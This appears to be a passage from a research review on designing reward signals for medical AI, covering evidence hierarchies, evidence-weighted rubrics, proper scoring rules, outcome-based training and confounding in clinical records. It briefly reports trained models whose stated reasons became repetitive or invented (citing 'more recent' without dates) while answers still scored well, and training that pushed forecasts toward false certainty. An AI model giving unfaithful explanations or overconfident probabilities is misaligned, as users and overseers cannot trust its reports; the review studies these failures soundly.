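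The philosopher Nancy Cartwright grants in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) that an ideal trial can prove that a treatment worked in the people tested, but concluding that it will work elsewhere takes knowledge the trial doesn't supply. Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate this in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) with a nutrition program that taught mothers in Tamil Nadu to feed their children better. A similar program in Bangladesh did little good, partly because mothers there often didn't control the family's food. Cardiologists made the same kind of mistake when they extended CAST's findings to people with quite different heart problems.

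GRADE treats such differences as indirectness and can lower the evidence's rating to reflect the doubt. A lower rating doesn't settle whether the treatment will work for this patient, and deciding which differences matter often takes a clinician. But a physician's experience also comes from particular patients and may not transfer. Cartwright's argument is a good reason to check whether evidence applies, but not a reason to prefer opinion over evidence that does.

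In *Down with the Hierarchies* (2014), the philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects to ranking evidence by method at all. A strict hierarchy would rank a small, careless randomized trial above a large, careful study without randomization. GRADE avoids this by letting reviewers adjust the rating, but the result then depends heavily on how they weigh one flaw against another. In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis* (1999), Jüni and colleagues showed how much this weighing can matter by applying 25 quality scales to 17 trials comparing two forms of the blood thinner heparin. On six scales, only the trials rated low-quality favored the newer form, while on seven others only those rated high-quality did.

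GRADE makes reviewers more consistent. In 2013, Mustafa and colleagues found that agreement between two raters was about 0.3 when they went by their overall impression and about 0.7 when they followed GRADE. It is less clear whether the grades are valid. In 2016, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested a version of GRADE on questions that research had answered with high certainty. They gave reviewers only part of the evidence and checked whether estimates with better grades were more likely to match the final answer. Someone using the grades to choose between an estimate that matched and one that didn't would have been right only 56% to 58% of the time, barely better than guessing. The test left out questions that never reached high certainty, so it may understate how informative the grades are. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat GRADE's four levels as measured probabilities.

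The physician Mark Tonelli objects to ranking expert opinion on the same scale as research evidence. In *Integrating evidence into clinical practice* (2006), he argues that clinical experience is a different kind of knowledge from research findings, so neither should always outrank the other. Trials report average results, which may not hold for the patient a doctor is treating.

This argument is convincing for some questions. Practice can teach a doctor which symptoms need an ambulance or how to reassure someone who is afraid of needles, and there may be no trial to consult. But when different kinds of knowledge give conflicting answers to the same question, a reward model must favor one. Experience is a poor guide to whether a drug prevents deaths unless the effect is huge. Cardiologists could hardly have noticed from their own patients that encainide and flecainide were causing deaths.

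As a middle course, some of the people behind GRADE have proposed separating an expert's opinion from the observations behind it. *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019), by Holger Schünemann, Yuan Zhang and Andrew Oxman, treats "This treatment works" as an opinion. "I have treated 20 such patients and 15 recovered" is evidence, though usually weak, and a panel can collect and grade it like any other evidence. Tonelli could fairly reply that doctors can't write down everything they have learned, and their memories of past patients are also selective. The distinction is still useful for building rewards. When a physician marks a criterion as "met" or prefers one answer, the developer records the opinion but not whatever observations led to it. Asking for those observations would show whether five physicians who agree each drew on their own patients or all relied on the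 same textbook.

### A proposal for HealthBench

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-ranking evidence. A model trained on rewards from HealthBench could therefore pick up regional biases and the habits of individual clinicians. They expect the most trouble in low- and middle-income countries, because HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases sparsely and its advice may not match local guidelines.

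Mutisya and colleagues propose linking every rubric criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline that includes systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. The evidence rating would influence the score, and "contextual override logic" would allow exceptions, which a developer might use where the clinic can't get the recommended drug. Later results would feed back into the reward. They offer this as a roadmap and report no model trained on it, so its benefits are still hypothetical.

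### One rubric with two sets of weights

An example from 1988 shows what weighting by evidence could change. A man who had a heart attack six weeks ago feels fine, but a monitor shows 12 extra heartbeats an hour. He asks whether he needs medicine for the extra beats. Answer A recommends flecainide to suppress them, while Answer B recommends a beta-blocker and leaving them untreated. Both tell him to call an ambulance if he faints or has chest pain.

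The points below are hypothetical, but a panel that believed in suppressing extra beats might have chosen similar ones. We get the evidence weights by multiplying the points by 1 for high certainty, 0.75 for moderate, 0.5 for low and 0.25 for very low. The evidence for beta-blockers rates as high certainty because large trials had tested them. In a 1982 trial of 3,837 heart attack survivors, 7.2% of those on a beta-blocker died, compared with 9.8% of those on placebo.

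| Criterion | Physicians' points | Certainty that it saves lives | Evidence-weighted points | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drug to suppress extra beats | 8 | very low | 2 | A |
| Recommends a beta-blocker | 5 | high | 5 | B |
| Says when to call an ambulance | 6 | low | 3 | A and B |
| Total available | 19 | | 10 | |
| **Score of answer A** | 14/19 = 0.74 | | 5/10 = 0.50 | |
| **Score of answer B** | 11/19 = 0.58 | | 8/10 = 0.80 | |

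A wins under the physicians' points, so training would make the policy more likely to recommend flecainide. The evidence weights favor B instead, a year before CAST showed that flecainide was killing people. Choosing B required only noticing that no trial had yet shown that the drug reduced deaths.

The result depends on how reviewers grade the evidence, however. Flecainide scores higher than the beta-blocker whenever the multiplier for suppressing extra beats is above 5/8, or 0.625. If reviewers had rated the evidence as moderate, flecainide would have earned 6 points against the beta-blocker's 5. Its lead would have been even larger if they had graded how well the drugs suppress extra beats instead of whether they save lives.

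Weighting every criterion this way also undervalues some useful advice. The advice about the ambulance loses half its points because no one has run a trial of it. Under the evidence weights, an answer containing only the beta-blocker would score 0.50, and one containing only the ambulance advice would score 0.30. Under the physicians' points, they would score 0.26 and 0.32. Ranking the ambulance advice higher seems better for a man who might faint tomorrow. Lyu and colleagues also found that physicians' corrections to machine-drafted rubrics made the trained model more consistent about when to send people to urgent care.

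A simple fix is to apply the multiplier only to claims that a treatment works. The total is then 13 points. A scores 8/13 (0.62) and B scores 11/13 (0.85). B still wins, and the ambulance advice keeps its full value.

The formula also fails after CAST, when there was strong evidence that flecainide harmed such patients. Multiplying the original 8 points by 1 for high certainty would give A all of its points back. So the direction of the evidence has to decide whether a criterion earns or loses points, and certainty should affect only how many.

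A developer can also leave the points unchanged and reward answers for stating the certainty of the evidence correctly. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) does this with 65 questions that recent Cochrane reviews answer. An answer earns 3 points for the right direction of effect, 2 for the size of the effect, 2 for naming a GRADE certainty level within one step of the review's, and 1 for wording that fits the level. Answers should state high-certainty findings plainly and use "probably" for moderate certainty, "may" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. An answer loses 3 points for overclaiming.

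Gumus tested four open-weight models that could search for the reviews. The models lost the point for wording more often than any other point, in 19% to 33% of attempts, and in 78% of those answers the wording was too strong. Gumus drafted the rubrics alone, and physicians are still reviewing them. An advantage of this approach over multipliers is that a model can mention a treatment with weak evidence and still get full marks if its answer makes the doubt clear. In 1988, an answer that explained flecainide's popularity and added that nobody knew whether it saved lives would have been accurate and useful.

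### Systems that already use graded evidence

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the links that Mutisya and colleagues propose. Its test, Med Evidence Bench, has 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that states a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a particular version of a source, drawn from about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, textbooks and similar documents. When a guideline changes, a developer could look up which criteria to revise, though Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this across successive versions.

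They store the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, as GRADE would suggest. Physicians chose the points based on clinical importance and the harm an error could cause, not on either field. Certainty affects only the wording of a criterion, such as whether a finding is "suggestive of" a disease or "diagnostic of" it.

The ten models tested answered at least 97.5% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. Given a patient's full laboratory report and no hint of what the problem was, the same models earned only 18% to 45% of the points. They did particularly badly on criteria that required them to state the relevant rule and name its source, averaging 16.5%. That figure is somewhat unfair, since the instructions didn't ask for sources. The models also had to match Chinese guidelines, so a response that followed equivalent international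 advice may have lost points. Still, the gap between the two tests suggests that these models would learn little from a reward for reciting guidelines and have more to learn about applying them to a patient.

*GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of rubrics. It starts with the lung cancer guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centers, and follows the citations three layers deep to collect papers. For each question, an AI agent searches this collection, notes how certain the evidence is, and writes criteria for what an answer must, should or might usefully include. The agent also writes penalties for unsafe advice, and a single critical error reduces the score to zero. An ensemble of AI judges then applies the criteria, and it agreed with a panel of five clinicians on 90% of the criteria.

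As in Med Evidence Bench, the points depend on importance and potential harm, not certainty. The agent also consults guidelines before systematic reviews and trials. This departs from GRADE, in which people rate the studies first and then write the guideline. Putting guidelines first brings in the panel's opinions along with its evidence. In 2011, Poonacha and Go examined the network's guidelines for ten common cancers and found that only 6% of 1,023 recommendations had both high-level evidence and uniform agreement among the panel. Another 83% had uniform agreement but lower-level evidence. The proportions may have changed since, but a rubric based on such guidelines could consist largely of recommendations that panels agree on without high-level evidence.

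Chen and colleagues found that models did worst where the evidence was thin. GPT-5 averaged 0.68 on treatment decisions that the evidence fully supported and 0.45 on those it only partly supported. Only seven questions were in the partly supported group, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A reward based on graded evidence would also give the least guidance on such questions.

Both of these are tests, but two other groups have trained models. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) selected 4,474 psychiatry articles using an evidence hierarchy from Oxford. They used GPT-5 to turn the findings into 18,569 training examples for a reward model. Their method, ClinMPO, then trains a policy on the reward model's scores.

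The scores follow a rubric that five psychiatrists wrote. An answer earns 2 points for each of five clinical elements, such as the treatment plan, and gains or loses 1 point each for clarity and organization. The evidence hierarchy influenced the reward model's input, but the rubric has no term for the grade of the evidence, so a treatment plan supported by a case report could earn the same 2 points as one supported by a dozen trials.

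ClinMPO did raise a small model's accuracy on 1,737 difficult psychiatry questions from 24.8% to 30.4%, a larger gain than the model got from training on the correct answers alone. Lin and colleagues also compared the reward model's preferences with those of three clinicians. Where both had a preference, they always agreed on which answer was clearer and agreed 97% of the time on which was better organized. They agreed only 72% of the time on clinical accuracy, so the reward model was least reliable where evidence should have helped most.

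*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for how it uses evidence. The model can search medical literature before it answers a question, and an AI judge scores each step against 15 yes-or-no criteria that clinicians helped design. The criteria include whether the search targets a real gap in the model's knowledge, whether the cited passage supports the claim, and whether it applies to this patient. One criterion rewards the model for explaining why it gives more weight to one source than another, such as an official guideline over a general background article. This is closer to a hierarchy of evidence than anything in ClinMPO's reward, but it doesn't grade the studies behind the guideline.

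The policy also gets a reward for choosing the correct exam answer. Adding the step-by-step scores raised average accuracy on seven medical tests from 41.0% to 47.8% for one small model and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a larger one, though the larger model's accuracy fell slightly on one test. Higher exam scores don't show that patients would do better.

A model can also be faithful to a weak study. The reward in *EvidenceRL* (2026), for instance, measures how far the supplied text supports an answer, not the quality of that text. Rewarding faithfulness too heavily may reduce accuracy. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), raising the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0 improved the use of evidence but led the model to hedge, and its accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%.

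None of these systems scales its reward by the certainty of the evidence. If a developer wanted to do so, grades that the AI judge supplied from memory might not be reliable. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their answers were no better than chance. The models were much smaller than today's best, and the test was hard. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, where the grade reflected how rigorous a trial was compared with others in the database, and a model could hardly infer that from a sentence about the result. Even so, it would be safer to look up a published grade than to ask the judge for one.

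### How much of a guideline rests on trials?

The main objection to this approach is that guidelines, the obvious place to look up evidence grades, are expert consensus too. *Health Information Standardisation as a basis for Learning Health Systems* (2020) gives the usual definition of a guideline, which mentions scientific evidence, experience and consensus together. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, offers expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal, according to *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025). *MedProbeBench* (2026) found that 43% of the claims in a sample of the World Health Organization's texts on classifying tumors carried a citation, though many of the others were definitions that hardly need one.

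Cardiology has better figures, and it is a field with unusually many large trials. Tricoci and colleagues (2009), in *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines*, counted the recommendations of the two main American heart associations by level of evidence. Fanaroff and colleagues (2019) repeated the count in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines*:

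| Guidelines | Recommendations | More than one randomized trial | One trial, or nonrandomized studies | Mainly expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, 2009 count | 2,711 | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| American, 2019 count | 2,930 | 8.5% | 50% | 41.5% |
| European, 2019 count | 3,399 | 14% | 31% | 55% |

A developer who linked every criterion to a cardiology guideline would therefore still be rewarding opinion about half the time. The strongest recommendations are only a little better supported. Tricoci and colleagues found 1,305 of them in the American guidelines, of which 245, or 19%, rested on more than one randomized trial. If the reward followed whatever guidelines recommend, it would treat a recommendation based on a panel's confident opinion the same as one based on a series of large trials.

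These counts give every recommendation equal weight. If doctors use the well-tested ones most often, trials support more of everyday care than the table suggests. Some recommendations also cover steps that don't need testing, such as taking a patient's history. But even where reviewers look specifically for trials, strong evidence is fairly rare. Of the 65 questions that Gumus took from Cochrane reviews, 12 had high-certainty answers and 23 had moderate-certainty ones.

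The objection is correct about what guidelines contain, but a graded guideline labels its recommendations, so a developer can tell which ones rest on trials and which on opinion. Physicians' ratings have no such labels, and on HealthBench physicians agreed with one another as often on questions that medicine hasn't settled as on those it has. With the labels, a developer can base the reward on evidence where it is strong and on physicians' judgment where it isn't, and can also reward the policy for telling the user which kind of advice they are getting.

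The labels also need dates, because review conclusions change. For 29 of his questions, Gumus could compare the Cochrane review's conclusion with an earlier version's, and 11 of the conclusions had changed. Kaul and Khurshid object more fundamentally that guidelines and similar summaries are coarse and often hide both uncertainty and differences between patients. They would like medical AI to learn directly from treatment results and eventually help write the guidelines.

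Good trials should outrank expert opinion on whether a treatment works on average, provided they measured something patients care about and included people like the one asking. The case is weaker for low-certainty evidence, because a poor study may be no more reliable than an experienced physician, and grades of certainty are only rough guides. For advice that no one has tested, the points physicians assign are still the best guide a developer has.

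## What happens when a model is trained on outcomes alone?

A developer can wait to see what happens and compute the reward from that, instead of asking physicians or looking up graded evidence. This outcome-anchored reward works well when the model predicts something its answer won't affect, such as an election. Medical advice is harder to reward this way because it changes what happens to the patient, and nobody sees what would have happened with different advice.

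### Rewarding honest forecasts

Suppose a developer asks a model how likely a bill is to pass by June. The model answers with a probability p, and in June the developer records y = 1 if the bill passed and y = 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². Lower is better, so the reward is the negative Brier score.

If the available evidence supports a 70% chance, these are the scores the model can expect:

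| Forecast | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The average is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p is 0.7. The model therefore does best by reporting the probability that the evidence supports, and the developer doesn't need to know it. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

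Some reasonable-looking rewards don't encourage a model to give accurate probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the model could be rewarded with 1 minus the distance between its stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward would be 0.3 + 0.4p, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one ignores how sure the model was, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

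Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model saw only articles from before a cutoff date, and a second model later looked up whether each event had happened. The reward, which is also strictly proper, was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual result.

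Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, an improvement of 27%, on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 questions generated in the same way as the training set, the Brier score improved by 19%. The starting model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. But the trained model also beat a model seven times its size that had not had this training, and no expert had rated any of the trained model's answers.

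The training algorithm can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then normally divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the right forecast is 0.9 and the model tries 0.9 and 1.0. The 1.0 forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so it scores 0.01 worse on average. But dividing by the spread makes the small gain and the large loss count equally. Since the gain occurs nine times out of ten, training pushes the model toward certainty.

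*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem. When the model was trained with the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When it was trained without the division, 7.9% were in those ranges, although that model sometimes produced gibberish. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that on questions with several possible answers, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one answer to another.

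The choice of score also affects the trained model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the same model with five strictly proper scores. The Brier reward led to the best Brier score and the logarithmic reward to the best calibration, though the two models were close. Calibration error was more than twice as large with a score that concentrates on errors near 50% as with the logarithmic reward. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

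All of these projects used events that were already over, which is risky if the model has read about them in its original training data. *Future-as-Label* and *AlphaBet* avoided this by training only on events settled after that data ended. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) also recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and trained on open questions. Each evening its system gives a model 500 questions about events due the next day. The model searches the web and answers with a probability, and the system stores the searches, reasoning and forecast without a reward. The next evening, the system looks up the results, fills in the rewards using the Brier score, and updates the model. Three small models made better forecasts after eight days of training.

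Han and colleagues dropped about 36% of the questions because they couldn't find a result in time. This does little harm if the delays are random. In medicine they might not be, because patients who are doing badly may be harder to reach by phone. The models could also look up betting odds on prediction markets, so they may have learned partly to copy other people's forecasts.

### Predicting which research idea works

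A developer can reward judgments of research ideas in much the same way, because other people have already run many of the experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training. The correct answer was the idea that had performed better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool to search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, the trained model chose correctly 77% of the time, up from about 52% before training.

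Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers to predict the winners of 45 pairs on language processing, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the model was right on 29 (64.4%), a difference of only seven pairs. The most accurate researchers on each topic, picked afterward, reached 60.0% as a group, so it is uncertain whether the model would beat the best researchers.

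On average, each researcher agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins. The coin-toss rate is above 50% because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. The small amount of agreement beyond chance didn't help the researchers pick winners.

The model also did fairly well on 33 comparisons based on the still-unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for Si and colleagues. It got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

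In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model trained on it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best version scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test set. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, neither GPT-5 nor any of their versions reached 50%.

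Some of these models had to explain their choice before answering, but the reward covered only the answer and its format. One model stopped giving reasons partway through training. When Mule and colleagues penalized short responses, that model repeated the same few sentences. Another often gave "more recent" as its reason for choosing an idea, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Both models still chose correctly more than 70% of the time. An outcome reward can improve a model's choices while the model's explanations become worthless, which would be a serious flaw in medical advice.

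Predictions of this kind can make real experiments more productive. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), researchers gave models lessons from earlier experiments and had them choose which experiments to run next. The best improvement they found was 15.8% larger than the best found without the lessons on the same budget.

### Judges that learn what a community approves of

Many research ideas never get a clean test, so some developers have used the later success of papers instead. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the more cited paper from its title and abstract. The best model was right 82.7% of the time. They then used a smaller one as the reward model for a policy that proposes research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the trained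 policy's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas.

Each citation records another researcher's decision to mention a paper, even though citations look like an outcome because they come after publication. The best judge had evidently learned what people notice and like, since it could also identify which papers had better peer reviews (88.5%) and which had attracted more attention online (86.3%), although Tong and colleagues hadn't trained it on either.

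Whether a model trained on citations also learns what is true depends on how citations relate to truth, which seems to vary by field. *Pandora's Box* summarizes a comparison of studies in leading psychology, economics and general science journals, where findings that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated. By contrast, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that reproducible models averaged 3.4 more citations than other models between 2013 and 2020. *Pandora's Box* adds that experts were good at predicting which findings would replicate when asked directly, so asking them may work better than counting their citations.

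In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journal prestige instead. They reduced each published article to a short pitch without its methods or results, and trained models to predict which of four tiers its journal belonged to. On 120 management pitches, the best model was right 59.2% of the time. The majority vote of a panel drawn from 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

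Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy, not "ground-truth quality". Their model beat editors at predicting what editors collectively do, which is useful for deciding where to submit a paper. Since the pitches left out the results, the model had little chance to learn whether the ideas were correct. If used as a reward, its score would be a more consistent form of expert approval.

### Seeing only one result per patient

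A forecaster who said 70% can work out how 40% would have scored, because the same event settles both. Similarly, Wen and colleagues had results for both ideas in every pair. But a doctor who prescribes a drug learns how the patient did with it, not how the same patient would have done without it. A developer has to estimate the missing result from other patients, who may differ in ways that affected which treatment they got.

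In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers noticed the mistake because that model was a readable list of rules. They decided against a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone being able to tell.

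Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but they all get intensive care and only 5% die. Other patients get ordinary care, and 10% die. The records would then show a lower death rate for patients with asthma. The 5% figure is a correct forecast for asthma patients who will get the usual treatment, and it would get a good Brier score. But a hospital that relied on it to withhold intensive care would triple these patients' risk of death. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the patient's condition influences both the treatment and the result.

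Researchers can reduce the distortion by comparing patients who were equally sick but got different treatments. This works only if the records include whatever led doctors to treat them differently, and doctors may not have recorded it if it was something like how frail a patient looked. Some similar patients must also have received each treatment. If every patient with asthma went to intensive care, the records can't show how they would have done with ordinary care. Doctors may cut back treatment because a patient is dying, which makes low doses look deadly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that standard evaluation can miss errors caused by this kind of "palliative confounder".

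Sometimes the outcome is missing. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem and illustrated it with bail. A court can find out whether a defendant skips trial only if the judge releases that person, so the records contain no such outcome for jailed defendants.

The same thing happens when doctors decide whom to test. Imagine 1,000 people with chest pain whose records look identical. Doctors test the 200 who worry them most and find a blocked artery in 40. Another 16 of the 800 untested people have an undetected blockage, which makes the true rate 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%. A model trained only on the tested patients learns a rate of 20% and would recommend far too many tests. If the developer records the untested patients as healthy, the model learns 4%, because the 16 missed cases are labeled healthy. The labels then depend partly on the doctors' judgment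 again.

Differences between decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the more lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so we can observe what those people do after release. Outcomes are still missing for people whom every judge would have jailed.

### Recording the wrong outcome

Even complete records can measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a program of extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system in the study spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same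 number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

Because the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, it underestimated how sick Black patients were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the bias fell by 84%. More cost data would not have helped, because the original label measured cost rather than health.

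A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, the way fewer extra heartbeats stood in for survival before CAST. Developers have good reason to use one, because blood pressure changes within minutes and deaths take months to count. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and harm the patient in some other way. In 2000, the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, reported a trial of 861 patients on ventilators. Patients given larger breaths had more oxygen in their blood over the first few days, but 39.8% of them died, compared with 31.0% of patients given smaller breaths. A reward based on early oxygen levels would have favored the larger breaths.

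### The AI Clinician

Treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how these problems combine. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned doses from hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states according to their measurements and chooses one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, not on experts' approval, but the developers limited the choices to doses doctors had given fairly often.

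The AI Clinician's developers trained it on survival to avoid surrogate measures. Their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), cites the ventilator trial and points out that doctors often give too much fluid to make a patient's numbers look good.

The system recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors had given on average. Since no patient had been treated on its advice, Komorowski and colleagues had to estimate from the records how patients would have done under it. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives the most weight to patients whose doctors chose the doses the system recommends.

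Patients whose treatment matched the system's recommendations at every step can be very rare. Each patient in the data went through about 14 decisions. If doctors had matched the system half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, would match at every step. An evaluator can give partial matches some weight, but the estimate may still depend on a small and unusual group. In 237 of the 750 states, at most 5% of patients had received the recommended doses.

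Jeter, Josef and colleagues tried this kind of evaluation on 5,366 patients in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In most of their runs, a policy of never giving drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug policy's score is based on the patients who got no drugs, and that these were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave.

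The reply shows that the system hadn't simply learned to withhold drugs. It also concedes that the evaluation can make a bad policy look good by picking out healthier patients, and patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations may have been healthier in ways the records don't show. However, Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a narrower group of patients, so their result is a warning about the method but doesn't show that the AI Clinician's doses were wrong.

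Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' usual doses. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This match is good evidence that the model describes what happened under those doses, but much weaker evidence about doses that doctors rarely gave. The researchers agree that their estimates may be biased and that the system needs testing on new patients before anyone uses it.

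Learned sepsis policies can also be unstable. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that one widely used method gave significantly different recommendations when the researchers changed the input measurements, the time step length, the reward, or even the random seed. Newer systems are also hard to evaluate, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) warns that maximizing recorded outcomes leads toward "treatments the records cannot verify".

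### How many patients it takes

Random assignment removes most of the bias, but leaves the noise. Suppose better advice reduces treatment failures in primary care from 2.0% to 1.5%, which would prevent a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.020 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

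That is more than twice as many as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which analyzed about 4,700 per group.

The formula assumes that patients' results are independent. If the trial randomizes clinicians instead of patients, each clinician's patients will tend to have similar results, and the required sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 94 patients per clinician, about as many as in Kenya, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the required sample size to about 20,800 patients per group.

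The noise is just as bad for a reward model that learns from pairs. If each pair matches a patient who got the better advice with one who got the worse, both recover or both fail to recover in 96.6% of pairs, so those pairs show no preference. When only one fails to recover, it is the patient with the worse advice 57% of the time, and the other 43% of the labels favor the wrong answer. A developer can average out this noise, but would need thousands of pairs for each kind of advice unless the model can apply what it learns about one complaint to others. A physician comparing the two answers would almost always state a preference, and that preference would be the better label even if it were right only slightly more than half the time.

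Trials need fewer patients when the outcome is more common or varies by degree. A trial designed to detect a drop in failures from 20% to 15% needs about 900 patients per group, although the relative improvement is the same.

### When to trust outcome labels

Outcome labels are most trustworthy when the model's answer can't affect the event and someone records the result whatever the answer was. Forecasting usually meets both conditions, but advice doesn't, so the developer needs to know why people got different treatments. The best way is to assign answers at random, for example by showing each user one of two answers that physicians consider safe.

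If the developer has only ordinary records, they must contain the main reasons for doctors' choices, and enough similar patients must have received each treatment. The developer can test the analysis on questions that trials have already settled. Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) used insurance records to imitate 32 randomized drug trials. Their results correlated with those of the real trials at 0.82 overall, and at 0.93 for the 16 trials they could imitate closely. So ordinary records can be quite reliable for comparing one drug with another. Sepsis doses that change every four hours are much harder to evaluate, because each dose depends on how the patient responded to the last.

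The label also has to be close to what patients care about. Costs and oxygen levels can improve while patients get no better, so the developer should ask whether the same is true of the label. Bad results shouldn't go missing more often than good ones, and the policy shouldn't be able to change the record without changing the patient's health. Finally, there must be enough bad outcomes to learn from. At a failure rate of 2%, a million records of a common complaint contain 20,000 failures, which is plenty, but 1,000 records of a rare disease contain only about 20.

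## How can expert judgments and outcomes be combined in one training signal?

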